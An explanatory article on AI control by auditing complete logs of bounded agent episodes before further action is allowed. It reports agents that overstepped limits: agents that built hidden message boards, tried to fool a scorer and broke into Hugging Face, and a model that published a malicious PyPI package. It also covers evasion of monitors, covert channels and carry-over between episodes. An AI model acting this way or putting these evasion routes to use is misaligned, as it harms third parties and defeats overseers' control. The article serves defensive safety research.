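# Auditing the full log of a short AI episode before permitting further action

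## What the scheme is and where it comes from

Auditing the full log of a short AI episode before permitting further action is a way to oversee AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by itself over many steps. The agent runs for a short, fixed time while software records everything it does. It then stops and takes no further action until an auditor has reviewed the whole log. The scheme belongs to AI control, a branch of safety research that looks for ways to get useful work from a model without having to trust its intentions.

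One round of the scheme has four steps:

1. A bounded episode. The agent runs once, from a fixed start, on a fixed budget of time, computation or money, to a definite end.
2. A complete log. Software outside the agent's control records the inputs, the text the model wrote, the actions it took, their results and the changes they made to other systems.
3. A full audit. After the episode has ended, an auditor (a person, another model or both) examines the entire log.
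4. A gate. A rule turns the audit's result into a decision: whether the next episode may start, and whether any held effect, meaning a result that the operators have so far kept from the outside world, may go out.

Then the loop starts again. Each step depends on the one before it. Without a definite end to the episode, the log is never complete, and an audit of an incomplete log covers only what somebody happened to record. The decision to permit further action can be no more reliable than the audit it is based on.

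### Agents, tokens and transcripts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. On its own, a model can only produce text. To make it an agent, engineers wrap it in a program that detects requests written in a set format, such as a request to run a command, open a file or fetch a web page. These requests are called tool calls. The program carries out each one and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model continues from there. The agent can affect the world only through tool calls.

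Most current models write reasoning text, also called chain of thought, before a tool call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four security incidents in a September 2026 assessment. The models alternated between reasoning and tool calls, with no human turn in between, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's analysts numbered each stretch of reasoning by the action that followed it, so the reasoning for action 100 is what the model wrote between actions 99 and 100. A transcript records, in order, everything the model read, wrote and did. The log includes the transcript and also changes to files, databases and running programs that may never have appeared in any text the model produced.

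In a hypothetical case, a company gives an agent one hour to repair a broken web service. The agent makes 200 tool calls to read error messages, edit configuration files, restart programs and run tests. The log is 500,000 tokens long, or about 375,000 words, and the run costs $20. At the end of the hour the service works again, but the company still has to find out what else the agent did.

### How it differs from other oversight

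The most direct alternative is live blocking, in which a checker examines each action the agent attempts and stops bad ones before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a classifier for the company's test environments. When the classifier detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape the environment, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. Unlike an audit after the event, live blocking can prevent harm, but the checker has to decide quickly and without seeing what the agent does next. If the web-service agent copies a customer file at call 60, the checker sees only the calls up to that point, but whether the copy was a sensible backup may depend on what the agent does with it at call 140.

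OpenAI ran into this limit with a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a security scanner blocked the model, which then reached the same end through steps that each looked acceptable alone. OpenAI concluded that monitoring must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" Its new monitor therefore reads the whole run so far and can pause the session, after which the user reviews it and decides whether the work continues. This is partway to a full audit, but the monitor still has to judge the run before it is finished.

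Human approval of each action is the oldest safeguard and the one people tire of soonest. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its default mode, Codex works freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, and asks the user before acting outside it. Of 10,000 actions in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 crossed that boundary, and each would have interrupted a user. At that rate, the web-service agent would stop its operator about 14 times in the hour, compared with 200 times if every call needed approval. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode in which the environment enforces no rules. OpenAI handed the approvals to a second agent, which mostly replaced approval by a person with live blocking by a model. In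 the snapshot, the second agent approved 713 of the 720 actions and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Auditing a sample is closer to the scheme, since it also happens after the fact. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often agents misbehave across thousands of runs, but it usually cannot clear a particular episode, which the auditor must do before permitting further action. If an auditor reads a random 5% of episodes, a single harmful episode has a 95% chance of going unread. Sampling steps within an episode also works poorly when the misconduct is spread over several of them. Suppose that three steps reveal a problem only when read together, and that each enters the sample independently with a probability of one quarter. All three will then appear in the sample in only one case in 64.

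The full audit's advantage over all of these is hindsight. The auditor knows how the episode ended and can interpret early steps in light of later ones. There is also time for slower methods, because the auditor doesn't have to decide in the second before a command runs. In its September assessment, Anthropic re-ran a model from chosen points in a transcript with the evidence edited, to find out whether its behaviour would change. It also showed single tool results to fresh copies of the model without the surrounding context, and examined the model's internal activity with interpretability tools, which try to read a network's computations directly. The extra work changed Anthropic's conclusion. In July it had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased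 towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly.

The July reading was also an after-the-fact review, but it was done hurriedly and with too much trust in what the models had written about themselves. Reviewing after the fact gives an auditor the chance to think, but doesn't ensure that the auditor takes it.

### Two forerunners

The idea of letting an AI finish before anyone inspects its work predates today's agents. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simple version in *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*. The operators physically confine the AI until a time T, then switch it off, and inspect its output only after that. The AI's reward, or its utility (the quantity it acts to maximise), depends only on events before T. Such an AI would have nothing to gain from manipulating its readers, because they see its output only after T.

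Armstrong mentions a technique that might enforce this. The designers define an event E that erases the output, and perhaps the AI too, at or before T. They multiply the AI's utility by 1 if E happens and by 0 if it does not. Every world in which a person reads the output scores zero whatever the AI does, so only worlds where no one reads it can affect the AI's choices.

The argument holds only if the AI stays confined until T, gives no weight to anything after T, and is not observed by anyone before T. Armstrong includes the last condition because people who watch the AI at work may intervene before T. What they do before T affects the AI's reward, so it again has a motive to influence them. A company that combines live monitoring with a later audit, as it has good reason to do, gives up this part of Armstrong's protection.

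Armstrong also noted that the approach works if its assumptions hold perfectly, but that "it is not robust if they are slightly wrong". For example, the AI's real utility might be U(before T) + ε · U(after T), where ε is a very small positive number. If the AI can slip a manipulative passage into its output without lowering the first term, the second term determines whether it does so, however small ε is. Two of Armstrong's related proposals tolerate this flaw better. In one, the AI outputs a numerical estimate and can manipulate the reader only through the least significant figures, and the designers can estimate how far it would go.

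Armstrong lists some repairs: making the output smaller, giving the AI a reward that it would have to sacrifice to work out a manipulation, and erasing the AI's run history. A longer log gives the auditor more information but also gives the AI more room to influence the auditor. Erasing the run history resolves that conflict, but it is awkward here because the run history is the log that a full audit examines.

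*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents an algorithm, with proofs, based on a similar intuition. The boxed myopic agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. Otherwise the episode ends at a time limit. The next one begins only when an operator starts it.

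"Myopic" has an exact meaning in this design. An episode has m steps, numbered from 0, and at step j the agent chooses its actions so as to maximise the expected value, given the history so far, of

r(j) + r(j + 1) + … + r(m − 1),

where r(j) is the reward at step j. The sum stops at the end of the episode. The agent can affect the outside world only once the door has opened, by which time the last term is fixed, so no plan for the outside world can raise the total. A reinforcement learner (a system that learns to maximise reward) would ordinarily have a reason to gain power over the people who hand out its rewards. Inside the room it has no use for power beyond the walls.

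Cohen and colleagues spend much of the paper on the risk that the agent, which must learn how its world works, learns the wrong lesson. Rewards are stored in computer memory, and the agent might come to believe that what counts is the stored number, which somebody could alter after the door opens. It might then try to trick the operator into altering it. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, the agent's past experience would not refute this belief. To address this, the scheme gives each candidate model of the world a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the memory the model may use during an episode and β lies between 0 and 1. Models that use more memory therefore start with less weight. A model that treats the outside world as frozen while the door is shut should need less memory than one that tracks outside events, so it should start with more weight. As β approaches 0,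 the probability that the agent will plan only with harmless models from some episode onwards approaches 1, but the guarantee does not specify when that episode will come.

It also rests on several assumptions. No information may leave the closed room, and nobody may have tampered with the computer. The true description of the world must be among the models the agent considers. The harmful models must need more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for this last assumption: among the better-scoring agents on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. The set of models must be enormous to include the true one, and in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) repeat that the algorithm is "not remotely tractable". They offer it as a guide for practical designs,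 and nobody could build it as it stands.

BoMAI has an incentive to give a convincing answer, but to give a correct one only so far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues do not count deceiving the operator in this way as a dangerous failure, since people can adjust the system and try again. But the door to BoMAI's room opens whether or not anyone has checked the answer, while the audit scheme keeps the door shut until someone has.

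Both earlier proposals rely on the agent's motives for safety. The agent doesn't try to influence the future because it gets no reward from it. Nobody can prove this about a present-day language model. The audit scheme doesn't need that proof because it judges an episode by what the agent did, but it does need a faithful log and an auditor able to understand it.

### What AI companies run today

Several parts of the loop are already in use. Anthropic wrote in an April 2026 risk update that it logs all runs during reinforcement learning and most evaluation runs. For agents working inside the company, separate models read transcripts after the agents have acted and flag suspicious ones, which human reviewers then examine. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* calls this offline monitoring.

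The coverage was wide but uneven. One of Anthropic's monitors processed all agent output, including reasoning, for most internal users of the most common set-ups. Another also processed the inputs, but only for 25% of the exchanges in which those agents acted. Since most transcripts contain many actions, this still covered most of the inputs. Researchers read about 50 runs a week. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, and acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample for evaluations. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, knows of no company besides Anthropic and OpenAI that has published anything about its offline monitoring, although Google and Meta also took part in the pilot study of internal agents behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

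AI developers also use gates, but for other purposes. At Anthropic, people review code before it enters the shared codebase, but they examine the finished code and need not read the log of how the agent wrote it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before it lets its own staff use a new model widely as an agent. This review happens once per model, and the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. In August 2026 Anthropic was also keeping some high-risk training environments closed until people had reviewed them by hand. OpenAI's monitor comes nearest to a gate on an episode because it can halt a single session. But it does so only if something looks wrong, so work can continue without the approval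 that the audit scheme requires.

No organisation is known to run the full loop, in which each episode waits for a full audit of the previous one. GovAI recommends that companies publish the time between an attack by an agent and its detection. Ordinary offline monitoring sets no limit on that delay, and in 2026 it lasted months for at least one serious incident. Under the full loop, any attack that the audit catches is detected within the length of one episode plus one audit.

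## How an episode is kept short and separate

The size of an episode determines how much an agent can do before the audit. Operators can limit the episode's clock time, tokens or number of actions. They can also restrict the agent's permissions and network access, which determine what it can reach.

Clock time is the easiest limit to impose, since a timer outside the agent's control can stop the run. But it is a poor measure of how much happens in a run. A faster model or a less busy server fits more steps into the same hour, and an agent that starts copies of itself can fit in many more. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the newsletter Latent.Space, reports that the OpenAI model can direct subagents, which are further agents working on parts of its task. If the web-service agent started nine subagents that each worked as fast as it does, the hour would contain 2,000 tool calls instead of 200, and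 the log would grow to about 5 million tokens.

A token budget that the agent shares with all its subagents closes this gap and limits how much text the auditor has to read. But ordinary programs use no tokens, so an agent can write a twenty-line script in seconds and leave it running for the rest of the hour. A limit on the number of actions has the same weakness, since one tool call can start a script that edits ten thousand files. Operators therefore also need to cap processing time and storage, and to stop every program the agent has started when the episode ends.

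A fixed token budget may also become too large as models improve, because a better model can complete longer tasks within it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a February 2026 estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimated that the longest cybersecurity tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled in length every 4.7 months since late 2024, measured by how long a human expert would need. At that rate, the same budget covers tasks nearly six times as long after a year, and newer models have since beaten the projection.

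Permissions and network access do not have this problem. The web-service agent has to edit configuration files and restart programs, but it does not need to read customer records or connect to more than a few known addresses. If it cannot reach the records, it cannot copy them, however many steps it takes. Software outside the model has to enforce the restriction. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the network isolation had worked as intended.

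### What a single run can achieve

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a current measure of how much damage fits into one run. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. It has no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and an older one never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these figures:

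| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, a small, weakly defended network that AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

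Either a 24-hour limit or a $200 budget would have cut off more than half of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy but let at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's finish. OpenAI released the two models about two and a half months apart, so a company that set either limit for the first model would soon have had to revise it.

The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore applies more to AI developers' own tests than to public use of the released model, and it does not show that a member of the public could break into a real company with it. Developers also switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, as Anthropic did in the evaluations that led to its four incidents.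 Each of the seven runs involved only one copy of a model and took 10 to 34 hours, so an episode that runs overnight is long enough for a serious attack.

The web-service agent's one-hour, $20 episode is much shorter and less expensive than even the fastest run on Zero Energy. But six such episodes take more time and money than that run needed, so short episodes offer little protection if each can continue the work of the last.

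### Carry-over

Anything that passes from one episode to another is carry-over. Engineers create some of it on purpose, such as memory files where an agent leaves notes for its next run. Some is a side effect. For example, a cache stores recently fetched files so that programs don't have to fetch them again, and agents that share one may be able to see what the others put there. An agent's output, such as a report, a changed setting or a code comment, also becomes carry-over when a later episode starts from it. Copies running in parallel can exchange information before anyone has audited any of them.

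Login details are especially useful to inherit, because they can give a new agent with tight permissions wider ones without it having to break into anything. CyberScoop described a case from outside testing in which GPT-5.6 Sol found credentials that another agent had left behind and used them to try to recover accounts.

Carry-over also lets an agent spread a plan over several episodes that each look harmless. In its first hour, the web-service agent repairs the service and writes in its maintenance notes that a test server accepts the main database's password. In a second episode, the company asks for faster backups, and the agent schedules a nightly copy of the customer table to that test server. In a third, the company asks it to let a contractor see some test results, so it opens the server to outside connections. Each step has an ordinary explanation, and an auditor who reads one log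 at a time might clear all three. The next morning, the customer records are open to anyone who finds the server, whether the agent planned this from the first hour or blundered into it.

An auditor could guard against this by reading all the earlier logs alongside each new one, but the total reading then grows roughly with the square of the number of episodes. For ten logs of 500,000 tokens each, the auditor would read 5 million tokens by reading each log once, and 27.5 million by rereading all the earlier logs with each new one.

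Alternatively, the operators can destroy the agent's machine after each episode and start the next from the same clean copy. A complete reset would also undo the repair, so they have to keep the finished work, such as the edited configuration files, once the audit has cleared it. They discard the agent's notes, its memory and any programs it left running, so the next agent has to learn how the system works from scratch.

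A simple model shows what this costs. Suppose a job needs W tool calls of productive work, each episode allows L calls, and the agent spends the first s calls of every episode finding its way around. The job takes W/(L − s) episodes and, in total,

W × L/(L − s) calls.

If the web-service company has a larger job with W = 1,400 and s = 60, one uninterrupted run needs 1,460 calls, which cost $146 at the original example's ten cents a call. Splitting the job into episodes of 200 calls takes ten episodes and 2,000 calls, for $200. With episodes of 100 calls, it takes 35 episodes and 3,500 calls, for $350. These costs exclude audits. With episodes of 60 calls, the agent would never get any work done.

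The loss is greatest on jobs that require a lot of background, and the newest models have improved most on long jobs. Latent.Space reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread, thousands of times the length of the web-service log. A short handover note in a fixed format would save some of the repeated work, but it would itself be carry-over, so the auditor would have to check every line.

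### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and invited three outside investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

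Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated software environment that was supposed to have little or no access to the internet. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from a shared internal service. Many of the agents used the same login for it.

According to OpenAI, the agents first used the service to communicate in May, during training. One agent had a task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the service, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, another agent with a similar problem left a note asking for a missing file, and others soon found such notes and added their own. The shared login already allowed this, so they did not have to break in. Later that month, some agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the notes.

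In late June, agents obtained administrator access to the service, and on July 4 their heavy use of the service caused an outage. OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It also removed the shared login from new runs and closed the weaknesses it had found. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. By the evening of July 8, agents had found another way to leave messages and were using it.

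The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires an agent to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in parallel, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the package service was one of the few things they could reach. Many were delighted to find messages there, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Within three hours of the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

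The individual budgets did little to limit what the group could do. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent went on to organise work for hundreds of others. Agents whose budgets had nearly run out volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own task but would give the rest useful information. Some left scripts that reported back to the board after the agents had stopped. Others stored copies of their notes there in case their containers reset. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

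The agents worked out within hours how to generate the flags. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some altered parts of their own transcripts as an experiment. OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

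They turned to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and that afternoon one ran its own commands on a production server. Less than 13 hours later, by OpenAI's account, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents on the board stopped abruptly early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

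Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack took part in it, although many recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and found them error-prone, so their account of the motives of the agents on the board is less certain than their message counts. Their evidence that the separation failed is much stronger, because they could trace messages on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

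Erasing the messages on July 6 removed the agents' earlier notes but not the conditions that produced them. The new runs again had impossible tasks, a shared service and thousands of copies of the same model. The agent that founded the main board did not know that other agents had started a different one some hours earlier. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. So copies of one model can arrive at the same idea without any information passing between them. OpenAI also noted that the model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier message board existed. Resetting the service would not have removed a habit learned then, because the habit would be in the model itself. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this is only a possible explanation.

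Shorter episodes with a gate might have stopped the attack. If episodes had been limited to 24 hours and auditors had kept pace, at least one round of audits would have fallen between the first message on the main board, late on July 8, and the break-in on July 11. Many transcripts mentioned the board openly, but an auditor would still have had to recognise its importance, and OpenAI staff had seen signs of the earlier boards in May and June without stopping the runs. A separate gate for each agent would also have been too weak, because an agent waiting for its audit could already have left its discoveries for others that were still running. Agents that share a service need to stop together, and auditors need to clear both the service and the agents before any agent continues.

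After the attack on Hugging Face ended, key material and code left by the agents involved remained in the shared cache. On July 19, agents running a different internal model in a separate evaluation found this material and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. That day's activity set off the alert that led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. OpenAI then moved every run in the research environment into its own small virtual machine, initially blocked all outgoing network traffic, and removed the package service from the environment.

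## Effects that occur before the audit

An audit can prevent an agent from acting further but cannot undo what it has already done. If an agent acts at time t, its episode ends at time E, and the audit takes another A hours, the action will have been in effect for (E − t) + A hours before anyone can respond to the auditor's verdict, unless something withholds its effect. For example, if the audit of the web-service agent's one-hour episode takes two hours, an edit made in the first minute is live for nearly three hours. Shorter episodes and faster audits reduce this delay but cannot eliminate it.

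How much the delay matters depends on the effect. Some effects are reversible, so the operators can restore the earlier state exactly from a copy they hold. Others are repairable, but the repair takes money, staff time or goodwill. Irreversible effects remain whatever anyone does. Disclosure of information needs its own class because it changes nothing on the system that leaked, so restoring that system from a backup doesn't undo it. Disclosure is also hard to notice. The computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) pointed out in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* that a program that does its job badly leaves wrong outputs as evidence, whereas one that leaks its user's data generally leaves no sign.

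Most of the web-service agent's 200 calls only read error messages or run harmless tests, so they leave nothing to undo. The rest might include these:

| Action | Class | Remedy after a failed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a configuration file | Reversible | Restore the saved version |
| Restarts the payment program at a busy time | Repairable at a cost | Trace the interrupted orders and refund customers |
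| Runs a test that adds fake orders to the live database | Repairable at a cost | Find and delete the fake orders |
| Deletes old error logs that nobody has backed up | Irreversible | None |
| Emails customers to say that the fault is fixed | Irreversible | Send a correction, which some will not read |
| Posts an error message containing a password on a public help forum | Disclosure | Change the password and assume that somebody copied it |

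An action's class depends on the circumstances. Staff can reverse a configuration edit in seconds, but if the edit opened the customer database to outside connections, anyone could have copied the records before it was reversed. Operators therefore have to classify an action by the worst that could happen before the audit ends, and a slower audit puts some actions in a worse class.

### How computers hold effects back

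Ordinary programs face a similar problem when they crash. In rollback recovery, a long-running program saves its state at checkpoints and restarts from one of them after a failure. Restarting cannot undo output the program has already sent to the outside world, such as a printed character or cash dispensed by a machine. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) call this the output-commit problem in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. Before sending any output, the system must therefore make sure it can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later.

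In the audit scheme, a failed audit takes the place of the crash, and the system releases no output until the auditor has cleared the steps that led to it. This takes much longer than preparing for a crash, because the auditor has to read the log and reach a judgement, whereas a system preparing for a crash only has to save enough data to reconstruct its state. The survey also assumes that programs stop when they fail, but an agent that goes wrong may keep working for the rest of the hour.

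Rollback can also spread from one program to another. If a program returns to a point before it sent a message, the program that received the message must also go back, and so may any program that received a message from the second one. Elnozahy and colleagues describe how this domino effect can return a whole system to its starting point. Agents that build on each other's unaudited work run the same risk, because one failed audit can invalidate all the work that followed.

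Optimistic concurrency control, a database technique from the early 1980s, lets a system do work before it has permission. A transaction, which is a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all, runs on a private copy of the data. The database then validates the transaction by checking whether anyone else has changed the data it relied on. If nobody has, the database writes the changes to the real copy. Otherwise, it discards them and runs the transaction again. The method is called optimistic because it assumes that conflicts are rare.

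An audit fits into the validation step, but the original check for conflicts is still necessary because other people keep working while the auditor reads. If an engineer edits the same configuration file during the audit, releasing the agent's version would overwrite the engineer's changes. Suppose other people's changes to something the agent relied on occur at random times, once every ten hours on average. The chance of no conflict in T hours is then e^(−T/10). That is 74% for a one-hour episode with a two-hour audit, but only 8% if the audit takes 24 hours, in which case most of the work that passed the audit would be discarded.

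For files and databases, operators can provide a staging copy as the private copy. The web-service agent edits a staging copy of the configuration and tests its repair there. After a clean audit, software moves the changes to the live service. This is safer, but it leaves the website broken for two more hours.

Once an effect has gone out, the only remedy is a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, traces this approach to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps, each with its own compensating action, and runs those actions in reverse order after a failure. Compensation does not fully undo an effect. A refund, for example, leaves two entries on a bank statement, and the customer may have missed a rent payment before it arrived. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI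 Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that a compensating action is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail.

### Undo and transactions for agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to language models in *GoEX*. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action, which they call post-facto validation, than to check the code before it runs. Their open-source system lets the model act first and protects the user through undo and limits on the harm an action could do ("damage confinement").

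To undo a request to an online service, GoEX looks up the opposite request in a table. If the table has no entry, GoEX has the language model write one and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new action, and developers who want a guarantee can fill in the table themselves. For databases, GoEX can either have the model write a reversing command and try it out on a small mock database, or have the real database hold the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. Holding it open guarantees the undo but can make other users wait. For files, GoEX uses Git, which stores earlier versions.

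Damage confinement is for actions such as sending an email, which nobody can take back after a short time. A user might let the agent read emails but not send them. GoEX's version was crude. It searched the user's request for the name of a service to decide which login details the agent needed.

GoEX fits the audit scheme badly in two ways. Its users judge outcomes and don't have to read the steps, so they could approve a working website without learning that the agent had also copied the customer table. Patil and colleagues suggest that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report. GoEX may also ask the model that took an action to write the undo for it. If the operators doubt the model's intentions, someone would have to audit the undo too.

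Later systems hold back more effects. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a bounded run of an agent as a database transaction whose effects spread only after validation. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether a later action can reverse them and whether software can delay them. In the paper's example, an agent books a holiday. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the confirmation email. Atomix lets the reservations go out at once, so the agent receives real confirmations, but holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

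In one test, Atomix stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. This result depends on developers labelling each kind of action correctly, because Atomix doesn't hold an irreversible action mislabelled as reversible. Atomix doesn't judge whether an action is a good idea, but developers can attach their own check just before release, and that check could be a full audit.

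Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built Cordon, a system that does some of the judging. Cordon applies an agent's edits to a staging copy that only the agent can see, and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each edit or message came from. In their example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the record shows that the message derives from a secret. At the end of the task, Cordon checks all the edits and messages together, then either sends the messages and copies the edits to the original, or discards them all.

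In 45 test tasks designed to end in a violation, Cordon intercepted every violation before it took effect. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late. Chen and colleagues built the tasks around the gaps that Cordon is meant to close, so the result shows that the mechanism works but doesn't measure how often it would catch unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. Cordon's checks are written rules, such as a limit on how many files a task may delete. Tasks ran about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, but that figure leaves out time spent waiting for approval, which would include the whole duration of a full audit.

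Systems that can roll back are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to do so.

### What nobody can hold back

An agent can continue without an answer to its email, but many other actions are useless without a real reply. If the web-service agent needs a new security certificate from a supplier, a stand-in reply will not repair the website. Even fetching a web page can disclose information, because the address the agent requests can contain data. The operators can end the episode and audit it before the request goes out, or let the request go and accept the risk.

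They could also simulate the reply, but an agent that often receives simulated replies has some reason to doubt that its actions have real consequences. In Anthropic's incidents, two of the models dismissed the real internet as a simulation. Atomix avoids this problem with emails by truthfully telling the agent that the emails are waiting.

Other leaks involve no message. Lampson asked how to keep an untrusted program from passing data to anyone except its user. Even with files and messages blocked, the program can vary how heavily it uses the machine, which changes how fast other programs run, and one of those programs can read the pattern as a signal. The signal may be slow and noisy, but Lampson noted that a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the program has some effect on speed. The bill for running the program can also carry a few bits of information.

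A staging copy does not block such covert channels, because the agent can use them without changing a file or sending anything. Lampson considered total isolation sufficient but impractical. Supervising software could instead force the program to use the machine in a pattern set in advance, by slowing it down or adding pointless disk operations. This may take a lot of machine time, and it takes less to limit how much information can leak and accept the remainder. A signal through machine load needs a receiver running at the same time, so giving each agent separate hardware removes much of the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need a covert channel, since they could leave each other messages in a shared package service.

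The log also affects the auditor, and operators can't hold this effect until the audit is over because the auditor has to read the log. If the agent has read customer records, the auditor may see them too. A persuasive passage may sway a person, and an auditing model may follow instructions in the log. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the package incident described next because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Operators can limit the damage by giving an auditing model no tools and letting it return only a verdict with reasons, but the verdict can still be wrong.

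### A malicious package and a deleted account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python packages. The model was taking a test built by an outside company, Irregular, in which it had to break into a fictional company and find a flag. The timeline Anthropic published in September covers 1,881 actions.

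By action 30, the model had used login details from the exercise to reach the real internet. It also found a document telling the fictional company's new developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. By action 69, it had decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for its target to install it.

To do so, the model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the first email providers it tried required a phone number. It spent most of the run on this problem. It tried to pay for a number with credentials for online payment processors, and looked for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. Early in the run, it had written that publishing to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then concluded that the internet around it was simulated, partly because the computers'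 clocks said 2026.

The model published the package around action 1,400. It was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One company's scanner exposed its login details to the package, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package. The model was preparing another package when its session timed out.

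Anthropic discovered this only later, when it searched old transcripts. Its July report covered incidents at three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything, so a company cannot rely on complaints to find out what its agents have done.

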